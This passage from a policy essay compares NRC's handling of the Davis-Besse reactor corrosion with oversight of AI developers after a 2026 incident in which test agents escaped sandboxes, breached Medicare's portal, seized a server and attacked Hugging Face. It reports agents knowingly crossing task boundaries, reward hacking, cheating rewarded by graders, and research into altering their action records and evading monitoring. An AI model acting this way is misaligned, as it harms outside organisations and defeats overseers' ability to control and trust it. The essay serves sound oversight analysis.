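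GAO added a sentence to its final report about the licensees' duty but otherwise kept its position. It answered that NRC had chosen to assume FirstEnergy's information was complete and accurate. The corrosion had gone on for years, NRC knew of several signs of trouble, and it could have asked for more information about the state of the lid. GAO seems right that a regulator that depends on the operator's evidence still decides how much of it to ask for, and in what form. A request for the unedited inspection videos would have taken someone at NRC a few days.

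GAO also wanted NRC to assess each licensee's safety culture, meaning how seriously its people take safety when it conflicts with other goals. Regulators in Finland, Canada and Britain already made similar assessments, which would have given NRC evidence besides the licensee's technical reports. NRC refused, arguing that such judgments are subjective and that examining how a company organises itself comes too close to managing it. The objection has some merit, but NRC preferred to infer the quality of management from a plant's results, and Davis-Besse's results were rated green, the best rating.

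### The Medicare portal

A frontier developer holds even more of the evidence than a reactor licensee does. It has the model, the test environment and the logs. Unless a victim notices something, the developer may also be the only party able to learn that an incident happened.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by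 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

Australia's government was also slow. Nobody there opened the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach for nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion in June, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

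OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to find the breach and four more to report it. Most of the anger was about the delay in reporting. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and called the response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. It would now notify those affected immediately, he said, and would support a legal duty to report breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

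The eight weeks matter more for safety. An OpenAI agent under test broke into the Medicare portal, which belonged to an outside organisation, about three weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face began. This was a very clear warning of that attack. The NRC's inspectors could at least see the deposits, whereas OpenAI appears to have had the record of the break-in all along but learned what it contained only when it went looking after July.

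OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the statement comes from OpenAI's review of its own logs, and the government may have little to check it against because its systems missed the breach. Davis-Besse had the same kind of information gap, but this one was wider because the Australians did not know there was anything to ask about until OpenAI wrote to them.

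### Asking without a licence

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. No court has tested the allegations.

Bonta's office describes the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least that many times during testing, and has not answered detailed questions about them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. He said it had published a technical report,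 commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

The two accounts could both be true, because a company can publish a good deal and still withhold the documents that an investigator wants. A court may decide whether OpenAI did so. If the attorney general's office is right about the admission, the office's best-known number, the 80 incidents, came from OpenAI. An investigator with no other source cannot tell whether the real number is far higher.

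FirstEnergy needed the NRC's permission to operate, so the NRC did not have to sue the company to get an answer to its bulletin. A state attorney general can subpoena a company and have a court enforce the subpoena, but the company can contest it and the process is slow.

The European Union comes closer to having a regulator for frontier models. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office has sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests cover security (including how well the companies contain their models), external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after agents from both had got into outside organisations' systems. Both companies had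 already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had judged the documents insufficient.

That judgment is a small but real difference from NRC's conduct in 2001, because the AI Office looked at what the companies chose to send and asked for more. It may not have the power to insist, however. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research, and that the office therefore has no authority over testing before a model's release. If they are right, the office could ask how OpenAI monitors the models it sells in Europe, but perhaps not about the experiment in which Hugging Face was attacked, which mostly involved a model OpenAI had never released. The argument for a wider reading is that a company that cannot contain a model during testing can hardly claim to have its risks under control by the day of release, and that the harm to other people is the same at either stage. But that practical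 argument does not establish that the act covers testing, and the dispute was still open when the office sent its requests.

### Outsiders on the inside

One proposed remedy is to have independent researchers work inside the developer as embedded evaluators. OpenAI's come from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo tests models for deception, while Goodfire and Transluce build tools for examining the inner workings of models. Together, these groups probably know more about frontier models than any government inspectorate does.

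Evaluators at OpenAI resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, but they work there with the company's agreement and have no legal right to be on site. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had that right and still missed the state of the reactor lid, because they read the licensee's account of the cleaning and had no time to look. An evaluator who receives summaries of incidents, or logs that the company has picked, is in much the same position. To do better, evaluators would need to choose what to search and be free to tell somebody outside the company what they find. It also matters whether they can stay if the company dislikes their conclusions. If the company can end the arrangement at will, they have a reason to soften their criticism.

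A good outside reviewer can find things that the company missed. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and that OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). This resembles the case of the corroded bolts in 1999, when NRC found a fault, heard what FirstEnergy intended to do about it, and never inspected the rest. OpenAI may well have fixed everything, but the reviewers would need another visit to check, and the company would have to allow it.

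Laws that require developers to report incidents address a different part of the problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both limits are well under the four weeks OpenAI took to write to Services Australia.

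But such a law probably would not have caught the Medicare breach. As enacted in 2025, California's act counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A reporting duty that applies only after an injury will miss most warning signs. The deadline also runs from discovery, so a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report and can let eight weeks or much longer pass without breaking the rule. To close that gap, a law would have to require developers to search their logs, as the French rules required inspections of nozzles.

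### Logs and videotapes

In one respect, AI should be much easier to audit than a reactor, because an agent works by issuing commands and writing text, and its developer can keep all of it. OpenAI found the June breach in August because it still had the record, and it has also been reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. In contrast, when FirstEnergy's staff washed deposits off the air coolers in 1999, they destroyed evidence that nobody could recover.

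Davis-Besse did have something close to a log, though, in its inspection videos. The tapes showed how little of the lid the camera could reach, and they later helped to convict Siemaszko. In October 2001, FirstEnergy told NRC that it had reviewed the tapes again and that they supported its account. A faithful record therefore existed throughout the dispute. Anyone who had compared it with the table would have seen that the table was wrong, but that did not help while the company was the one describing the tapes.

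An AI developer's logs raise this problem on a larger scale. An auditor who spent one second on each of a billion runs, which is fewer than OpenAI reviewed, would need about 32 years without a break. In practice the auditor has to search with software, very likely including another AI model, and will find the kinds of misbehaviour that the software looks for. If the developer also supplies the software, the auditor still has to trust the developer.

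The logs may also be incomplete. An agent that gets out of its test environment may act where the developer records nothing, and one weakness that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide some of their actions from monitoring. The NRC's rules required FirstEnergy to keep records good enough to prove the quality of its work, but a US AI developer has no licence that sets what it must log or how long it must keep the logs.

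Complete logs probably make AI easier to audit than a reactor, provided the auditor has the raw records and chooses the searches. In 2026 outsiders met those conditions only in part and for short periods. Records that the developer does not control could partly make up for this. When an agent attacks someone else's computers, the victim's machines may keep such records, as Hugging Face's did, and an auditor could compare them with the developer's own logs to find out how much those logs leave out. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so there should be plenty of material for the comparison.

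## Reclassifying anomalies as routine

FirstEnergy staff and NRC inspectors noticed most of the signs at Davis-Besse. The staff measured the leak, washed the acid off the air coolers and sent the rust to a laboratory. Over about three years, these signs came to be treated as maintenance jobs, although nobody decided that a corroding lid was acceptable. This happened in four steps. A known fault seemed to explain a sign, the sign was tolerated because it was within a permitted limit, regular cleaning made it seem ordinary, and inspectors left it out of their reports because of a rule about what they should record.

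### The leak and the limit

A reactor of this type always loses a little water. Staff estimate the loss by comparing how much coolant the system should hold with how much it does hold, then subtract whatever they can trace to a known source. They call the rest unidentified leakage. The method is so rough that on some days the result is negative.

Between 1995 and mid-1998, unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less, according to GAO. It then rose to as much as 0.8. Most of the increase had a known cause, a leaking relief valve on the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. NRC's inspection team traced the increase to a pipework change that FirstEnergy made in October 1998. Until then, water that leaked past the relief valves had flowed through a drain line to a separate tank. Afterwards, it escaped into the containment building and counted as unidentified.

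In 1999 FirstEnergy shut the plant down, repaired the valve and reconnected the drain. The leakage fell, but only to between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, at least two and a half times the old level. An NRC inspection report concluded that the company's efforts had been effective, which was true only of the valve repair.

While the valve was leaking, a small leak in the lid would have been very hard to detect. After the repair, the valve could no longer explain the measured leakage. Staff went into the containment building several times to look for another source and found nothing definite. They attributed the leakage to the flanges, the bolted joints above the lid, because flanges had leaked before. They also noted that the plant's leakage was close to the industry average.

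The NRC did not press the matter, because its limit for unidentified leakage was 1 gallon a minute. The limit dated from 1973 and reflected what instruments could measure then. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute (36 gallons a day), which is one-fortieth of the limit. A plant could therefore stay well within the limit while acid corroded through its lid.

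Yet once somebody traced the same water to the reactor's lid, it was grounds for a shutdown under the rule on pressure boundary leaks. The NRC had not enforced that stricter rule consistently either. Its own task force thought the inconsistent enforcement might have encouraged the belief that leaking nozzles were not a safety problem.

Still, the leak figures by themselves did not reveal the problem with the lid. The nozzle's leak of 0.025 gallons a minute accounts for at most a little over a quarter of the extra leakage that remained after the repair, so much of the rest probably came from somewhere else. The NRC's team concluded that leakage trends alone were not a reasonable way to detect a cracked nozzle, but it criticised FirstEnergy for not considering them together with the acid and the rust.

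### Acid on the coolers, rust in the filters

Coolant that escapes as steam carries fine boric acid particles around the containment building. The particles settle on the cold fins of the air coolers, and staff have to wash them off. The coolers seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, by GAO's count (the figures from NRC's team add up to 27).

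Seventeen of those cleanings came between November 1998 and May 1999, when the relief valve was venting into the building, so the valve was a reasonable explanation for them. The later ones are harder to explain. In the summer of 1999, after the repair, staff noticed that the acid coming off one cooler was rust-coloured. They put this down to leftover humidity from the shutdown, the age of the acid and surface corrosion on the coolers. The coolers then stayed clean enough for about ten months, which must have reassured them.

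In the spring of 2000 the crew repaired five flanges that they believed were leaking. If flange leaks had been fouling the coolers, the coolers should have stayed clean after the repair. But staff had to clean them again in June, and did so eight times over the following year. Flange leaks in earlier years had not fouled the coolers.

GAO found that FirstEnergy had by then made the cleaning routine maintenance, and that NRC did not think it significant enough to justify extra inspections. People mostly check whether a scheduled job has been done. A crew could clean a cooler properly without anyone having to ask why it needed cleaning again. At the final shutdown, staff removed another 15 five-gallon buckets of acid from the coolers and their ducts.

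Staff normally changed the filters on the radiation monitors once a month. From May 1999 they had to change them every one to three weeks, and by November sometimes every day or two. FirstEnergy installed two large air filters in the building and moved the monitors' sampling points. The monitors' own filters then lasted longer, partly because less of the material that indicated a problem was reaching them.

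The company also sent the yellowish-brown material from the filters to an outside laboratory. In November 1999 the laboratory reported that the material contained iron oxide so fine that it "probably was formed from a very small steam leak", and that it did not appear to come from general corrosion of bare metal in the building. This was close to a correct diagnosis, more than two years before anyone saw the hole. FirstEnergy never explained the iron. NRC's inspection reports that summer and autumn credited the company with trying hard to find the cause, and described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel". This fairly described the trouble the filters gave the staff but did not address what the rust might mean.

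Staff reasoned about the lid in much the same way. FirstEnergy's procedure warned that rust-coloured boric acid was a sign of corrosion, but when the crew found rust-brown acid on the lid in 1998, they recorded it as "old deposits". Staff had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only one in 1998, although the pile of acid had grown both times.

By 2000 the deposits were so hard that the crew needed crowbars to remove them. So much acid had built up under the flange of nozzle 3, the nozzle beside the hole, that they could not inspect the flange fully, so they counted it as leaking. According to the NRC's team, the staff apparently never considered that the acid might have come from a crack below. They reasoned that acid had been on the lid for many years and nobody had ever found a problem.

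### What the inspection reports left out

Until the spring of 2000, the NRC's inspection reports on Davis-Besse mentioned the leakage, the acid and the rust. The agency then restricted its reports to issues of more than minor significance. The leakage was below the allowed limit, so it counted as minor, and later reports did not discuss it.

A rule like this is reasonable, because a report full of trivia is hard to use. But someone who read only the reports on Davis-Besse could have concluded that the trouble ended in 2000. Small findings may also matter only in combination, and nobody can combine them if inspectors have not written them down.

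NRC also shared the information poorly among its own staff. Regional officials told GAO that they did not routinely tell managers or technical specialists about information they considered unimportant. The branch chief who supervised the oversight of the lid inspection in 2000 said he had not known about the coolers or the filters, and might have sent inspectors to look if somebody had asked. In 1999 NRC had also closed the office that analysed operating experience from plants across the country. So inspectors had to decide whether the signs were important before the people best able to judge them had seen them.

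On 25 February 1983, the protection system at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey signalled an automatic shutdown, but both of the circuit breakers that should have shut the reactor down failed to open. An operator shut it down by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

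At Salem, the operator's own action was enough to explain why the reactor had stopped. In Generic Letter 83-28, sent that summer, the NRC asked licensees to describe how they would analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting. The requirement made sense because the failure on 22 February had left no obvious damage.

### Two months of signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack traces the behaviour to early May 2026, when agents in training encountered tasks they could not complete. On 8 May an agent that needed files from the internet, which it was not allowed to access, tried to reach it anyway and failed. Four days later another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet, partly by using what they had learned from one another. An OpenAI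 team observed part of this activity at the time.

The alert of 27 June came from a security tool that had detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. The responders traced the scanning to agents in an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents had improvised a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test, most likely because ExploitGym is a hacking test and they expected to see hacking. But the test had assigned the agents particular pieces of software to attack, and OpenAI's own network was not one of them.

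The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity knocked out a shared server. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

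OpenAI had repaired a real weakness, much as FirstEnergy had repaired a faulty valve. In both cases the trouble continued, which showed that the repair had not fixed all of the causes. OpenAI had three days to notice this before its agents attacked another company, compared with more than two years for FirstEnergy.

The message board was handled the same way as the deposits at Davis-Besse. Responders identified it on 27 June, but the most important part of their finding was lost over the next eight days, and according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the server incident in early July did not know about the board.

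This account of how staff handled the signs comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings of researchers from METR and Redwood. OpenAI formally let them examine events from 26 June onwards, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, and the company's own investigation was outside their remit. They therefore could not check why the on-call staff let the test run. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

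### Cheating as a common problem

AI developers have no licence that sets a limit like the NRC's gallon a minute, so their staff have to decide for themselves how much model misbehaviour is normal. One obvious way is to compare it with what they usually see.

The agents in the July attack were trying to cheat on their test. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem, found in all current frontier language models. It says that it works on the problem constantly and has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. All this may be true, but a common fault can still be serious, and FirstEnergy also took comfort from leakage near the industry average.

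Much of the cheating is fairly harmless. OpenAI says the vast majority involves finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history, and that developers sometimes want a clever shortcut. But the same category also includes a model that breaks into a server to get an answer, so the total number of cases is a poor measure of the danger.

OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant during the run, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply. Someone who watched only the overall rate would have missed this increase, just as the leakage at Davis-Besse looked steady while rust was collecting in the filters. OpenAI found the pattern only afterwards because its monitoring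 of models' written reasoning had focused more on internal coding work than on research runs.

Automatic grading can hide a warning sign more completely than the NRC's reporting rule did. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent accessed the original without authorization and copied it, and the grader rewarded the answer and recorded a success.

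The reward also made such behaviour more likely in future, because training strengthens whatever is rewarded. Misreading the deposits at Davis-Besse gave the acid more time to corrode the reactor vessel head, but it did not cause the nozzles to leak. A developer that misreads cheating during training can end up with a model that cheats more, so careless classification is probably more harmful in AI.

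It also affects how people judge what a model can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, is 11 hours if successful cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Neither choice is clearly right, because a model that cheats has not done the task but may have shown considerable skill in avoiding it. A regulator that wanted to limit time horizons would first have to decide how to count cheating, and that decision could matter more than where it set the limit.

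### What "misconfigured" explains

Other developers besides OpenAI have had models get into other people's systems. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the tests as misconfigured.

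A misconfigured test explains how a model could reach an outside organisation, but it may not explain why the model attacked once it got there. If the instructions implied that every machine within reach was part of the exercise, the model did roughly what its testers asked, and correcting the set-up may be enough. If the model had reason to think the machines belonged to somebody else, the developer also has to deal with a second fault that correcting the set-up will not fix.

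A developer can find out which it is by correcting the set-up, stating plainly what is out of bounds, and running the test again. OpenAI tried something similar after the July attack. It built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. But OpenAI called some of these experiments preliminary, and a developer that wants to measure a model's full abilities will keep testing it without those protections. It is also hard to know how much a model's good conduct in such a test proves.

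The title of OpenAI's first announcement called the attack a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). Within about five weeks, by late August, OpenAI was also describing the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, but they call for different repairs. People who think they have a security problem will close the holes in the network, as OpenAI's responders did on 5 and 6 July, but they will also look at how the company trained the models if they think the models are misaligned.

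### Faulty rewards and "rogue" agents

Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that "rogue" is the wrong word for a faulty reward function is also about classification. Common Dreams quoted her as adding that such terms lead to groupthink, and that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing (confining software to a sealed test environment). If she is right, an overseer who treats every such incident as a machine rebellion will look in the wrong place and may miss an ordinary engineering fault.

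OpenAI's findings support much of this. During training, the company had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles. It then gave them many tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bad rewards and broken tasks explain much of the agents' behaviour, with no need to assume that they were rebelling.

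Her account fits less well where she describes the task as one the AI "was directed and given access to do". OpenAI had directed its agents to exploit the software it assigned to them, but nobody had given them access to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Some also researched how to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers. A faulty reward could produce all of this. But clearer instructions may not be enough to stop an agent that recognises a boundary and crosses it, which is a different problem from an agent failing to notice the boundary.

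Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, was more alarmed, saying "the AI itself was the attacker". Yet he also thought the model simply wanted to do well on an exam. He and Khlaaf seem to disagree less about the cause than about how worried people should be.

A faulty reward function is more worrying than a hole in one server, which can be patched, because it may affect every model that the company trained in a similar way. Yet people may treat "faulty reward function" as a familiar problem and investigate no further, as FirstEnergy's staff did with the flanges.

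### Telling sorting from tolerance

Overseers cannot investigate every report from a plant or every run by an AI agent, so they have to set most of them aside, and they are usually right to do so.

Classifying an anomaly as routine becomes tolerance of a warning sign when people keep the explanation after it has failed. The staff at Davis-Besse could have checked each of their explanations. If the relief valve was the cause, leakage should have returned to about 0.06 gallons a minute after the repair, but it did not. If leaking flanges were fouling the coolers, the coolers should have stayed clean after the crew repaired the flanges in 2000, but they needed cleaning again within weeks. If the deposits were left over from the flange leaks, they should have been white or light in colour, and the pile should have stopped growing when the leaks stopped. The company already had the results of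 these checks, none of which required knowing about the hole.

By this standard, it was reasonable to blame the valve in 1998 and to repair it. Tolerance of the warning signs began later in 1999, when the leakage stayed high and the laboratory reported a steam leak. At OpenAI, it was sensible to close the weaknesses on 5 and 6 July, but a mistake to resume the tests without establishing why agents had taken over a server. By then, responders had known about the message board for more than a week.

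A limit can settle whether an anomaly is routine only if it suits the fault in question. NRC could learn little about a leak of 0.025 gallons a minute from a limit of one gallon a minute. Visual inspection was far more sensitive, since NRC's team calculated that a leak of 0.001 gallons a minute would leave about 15 pounds of boric acid a year near the lid. But a crew could spot the new acid only if it had removed the old. Similarly, a developer that wants to notice when cheating gets worse has to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones before it counts them.

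METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root cause of the most serious incidents. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Nobody could do this for every odd log entry, so it makes more sense to reserve it for incidents that did serious harm and those where a repair has already failed.

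OpenAI has also changed how its staff should respond to the most severe alerts from its monitors. The teams on call now have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that an alert is a false positive, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a real improvement, because the alert of 27 June was not a false positive. People decided that what it had detected was harmless, as people at Davis-Besse did after correctly detecting the leak, the acid and the rust. Under the new rule, that judgement is not an accepted reason to carry on.

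However, the rule applies only to the alerts that OpenAI's system grades as most severe. If those alerts are frequent and mostly harmless, staff will be under pressure to narrow the definition of severe, and some true alerts will again be graded too low for the rule to apply. An outside overseer would therefore need to see the alerts that OpenAI grades as less severe and know when the company changes its grading.

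## Reluctance to halt

By late November 2001, NRC's staff had written an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year, and the agency's lawyers had agreed to it. The staff thought the reactor was very probably leaking. Yet within two weeks NRC had formally agreed to let it run until 16 February. FirstEnergy's false letters and the cost of an extra shutdown both played some part. But NRC had enough evidence to act even without an honest answer from the company. It held back largely because of what it thought it had to prove first.

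### The order that NRC drafted

NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be unsafe but had not clearly broken a rule. For Davis-Besse, its staff used NRC's guidance on licence amendment requests, which lists five safety principles. A senior official later told GAO that the case was a "learning tool", because NRC had not really used this method before to make a decision about a running plant.

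Samuel Collins, director of the NRC's reactor office, set out the case for a shutdown in *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1* (2001). FirstEnergy claimed to have inspected 45 of the 69 nozzles in 2000, which was an overstatement. Even by its own account, it had not inspected 19 of them since 1996, if ever. Ten plants in the same high-risk group had recently inspected their nozzles, and nine had found cracks. Collins concluded that it was "highly probable" that Davis-Besse was leaking and therefore violating its licence.

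He found that the plant met only the first of the five principles, compliance with existing rules. It had carried out the inspections that the rules required, but those rules did not make anyone remove the insulation over the lid, so an inspector could follow them and miss a leak. The other four principles failed for related reasons:

- Defence in depth means keeping several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the outside world. NRC could no longer count on one of them, the boundary that holds the reactor's water.
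- The plant had to keep a sufficient safety margin, but a leak might go unnoticed until a nozzle broke off.
- The increase in core damage frequency had to be small, and the staff knew too little about the cracks to say that it was.
- Somebody had to monitor whether the risk estimate was holding up. FirstEnergy's estimate relied on assumptions that nobody could check without an inspection.

The order would have kept the reactor shut until NRC's staff had accepted the results of a full inspection.

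At the end of November NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned, and to take some precautions until then, such as running it at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605. The official who called the measures "window dressing" pointed out that such a small change would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks.

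The measures do not seem to have persuaded the staff that the plant met the principles. According to GAO, the staff reported in briefings on 29 and 30 November that the plant probably also failed the first principle and that it still failed the fifth. NRC formally accepted FirstEnergy's offer on 4 December. It promised to send its reasons soon but took a year. GAO found that those reasons did not explain how the plant had come to satisfy the principles.

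### A leak that only a shutdown could prove

The obvious ground for a shutdown was the licence's ban on pressure boundary leaks, but officials believed they could use it only if they knew of an actual leak. By Collins's account, the leaking nozzles at Oconee had each lost less than a gallon of water a year, which is far too little for the instruments on a running reactor to detect. Nobody could examine the nozzles for leaks until the reactor stopped. GAO called this a Catch-22, since NRC wanted evidence of a leak before ordering a shutdown.

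In his draft order, Collins treated not knowing the condition of the nozzles as a reason to stop. He cited a "potentially hazardous condition" and wrote that he lacked reasonable assurance of the public's safety. It is unclear whether he meant to use the draft. NRC's Inspector General reported that Collins said he never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it.

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected this account on behalf of the Commission. He wrote that no senior staff member remembered the director raising such doubts, and that NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date. He also denied the Inspector General's claim that the agency had demanded "absolute proof" of danger. He said NRC needed to know of a leak only if it wanted to cite a breach of the licence, and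 that it had planned to act on other grounds.

Meserve seems to be right about the law, and GAO accepted that nobody had raised a legal objection to the draft. But this makes the decision harder to defend, because if the NRC could shut the plant without proving a leak, it did not have to wait for evidence that it could get only by shutting the plant.

Officials may still have worried about defending an order that rested on an inference. Collins's own draft spelled out FirstEnergy's right to ask NRC to lift the order's immediate effect on the ground that it rested on "mere suspicion". As of 2004, NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom, where it knew that operators were sleeping and did not have to infer a problem.

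The low number of orders somewhat exaggerates NRC's reluctance, because a licensee that expects an order will often stop first. The threat of an order led FirstEnergy to shut down six weeks before its original date. Those six weeks may have mattered, because the most pessimistic of NRC's later estimates had the lid holding only until about the middle of April, roughly two weeks after that date.

How managers framed the choice for their staff probably mattered more than the law. On 28 November Brian Sheron, whom GAO's consultants identified as the key decision-maker, asked the technical staff whether they could accept a delay until 16 February. Three objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until that date, and nobody did. This is the unanimous agreement that Meserve cited in NRC's defence.

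An engineer who did not know the state of the nozzles could honestly have answered no to both of Sheron's questions. That uncertainty was a reason not to run the reactor under the first question, but it had no weight under the second. NRC's rules required the licensee to show that the reactor was safe, but by the end of the meeting the staff had to show that it was dangerous.

GAO recommended that NRC write specific guidance on shutdowns, including how good the evidence had to be. NRC declined, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers could decide the rest after consulting their experts. NRC had made its November 2001 decision this way.

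### The risk estimate

To estimate the increase in core damage frequency, the staff multiplied the yearly chance of a nozzle failure by the chance that such a failure would damage the core:

2×10⁻² × 2.7×10⁻³ = 5.4×10⁻⁵ a year

Under its guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a change that raised a plant's core damage frequency by 10⁻⁵ a year or more. The estimated increase was more than five times that limit, enough to roughly double the plant's existing frequency.

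The ceiling applies to a yearly rate, and FirstEnergy wanted only seven more weeks. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, so the added chance of core damage over the delay comes to 7×10⁻⁶, or 1 in 140,000. NRC's figure was 5×10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. According to a footnote in GAO's report, NRC treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4×10⁻⁶, and then lowered that to 5×10⁻⁶ to account for uncertainties. GAO's consultants described it as rounding 7 down to 5. Uncertainty is an odd reason to lower an estimate, since the true figure could just as well have been higher.

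The staff had already made a larger adjustment. Their first estimate for a nozzle failure was 3.4×10⁻² a year, but one analyst cut it to 2×10⁻² because he wanted a best estimate and thought the original too cautious. His reason was respectable, but without the two adjustments, the added chance of core damage over the seven weeks would have been about 1.2×10⁻⁵. Industry guidance that the consultants reviewed rules out anything above 10⁻⁵, and allows a risk between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ if the operator takes steps to manage it. Under that guidance, the delay would have been forbidden without the adjustments, but was allowable with them if FirstEnergy took precautions, which it was offering to do. There is no sign that anyone adjusted the figures for that purpose.

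The NRC did make its own assessment of the risk, though. It gave FirstEnergy no credit for the 1998 and 2000 inspections because it thought their records were too poor. As a result, it estimated the risk of a nozzle failure at about eight times the company's figure.

The calculation covered only cracks running around a nozzle and left out corrosion. Cracks running along a nozzle are less likely to break it but can leak water onto the steel, and the consultants believed such cracks had caused most of the damage at Davis-Besse. NRC staff assumed that escaping water would leave only harmless crystals.

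They had reason to doubt this. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, reported in 1987 that boric acid had corroded carbon steel in tests at about 4.8 inches a year, fast enough to get through Davis-Besse's lid in under 18 months. In an internal memo in 1994, NRC staff recognised that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but put the danger at least six to nine years away. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, published a report with more test results in 1998. An NRC official later explained that the staff had not considered the results because the institute had never formally submitted the report. The institute said it had not done so because the NRC charges a fee for submissions.

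The staff also did not estimate the uncertainty in their figure. They later told the consultants they believed it was accurate to within a factor of two or three, but did not say why. The consultants thought the true uncertainty was so large that the estimate was of questionable value. Even the staff's own margin of error would not justify the decision. If the estimate was three times too high, the real figure was still 1.8×10⁻⁵ a year, nearly double the ceiling.

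### NRC's defence of the number

The NRC mainly argued that the risk was temporary and that it had sometimes allowed much higher risks for short periods at other plants. In 2004 its officials also argued that the ceiling applied to the average risk over the year. If the extra risk was 5.4×10⁻⁵ for seven weeks and zero for the rest of the year, the average was about 5×10⁻⁶, below the ceiling.

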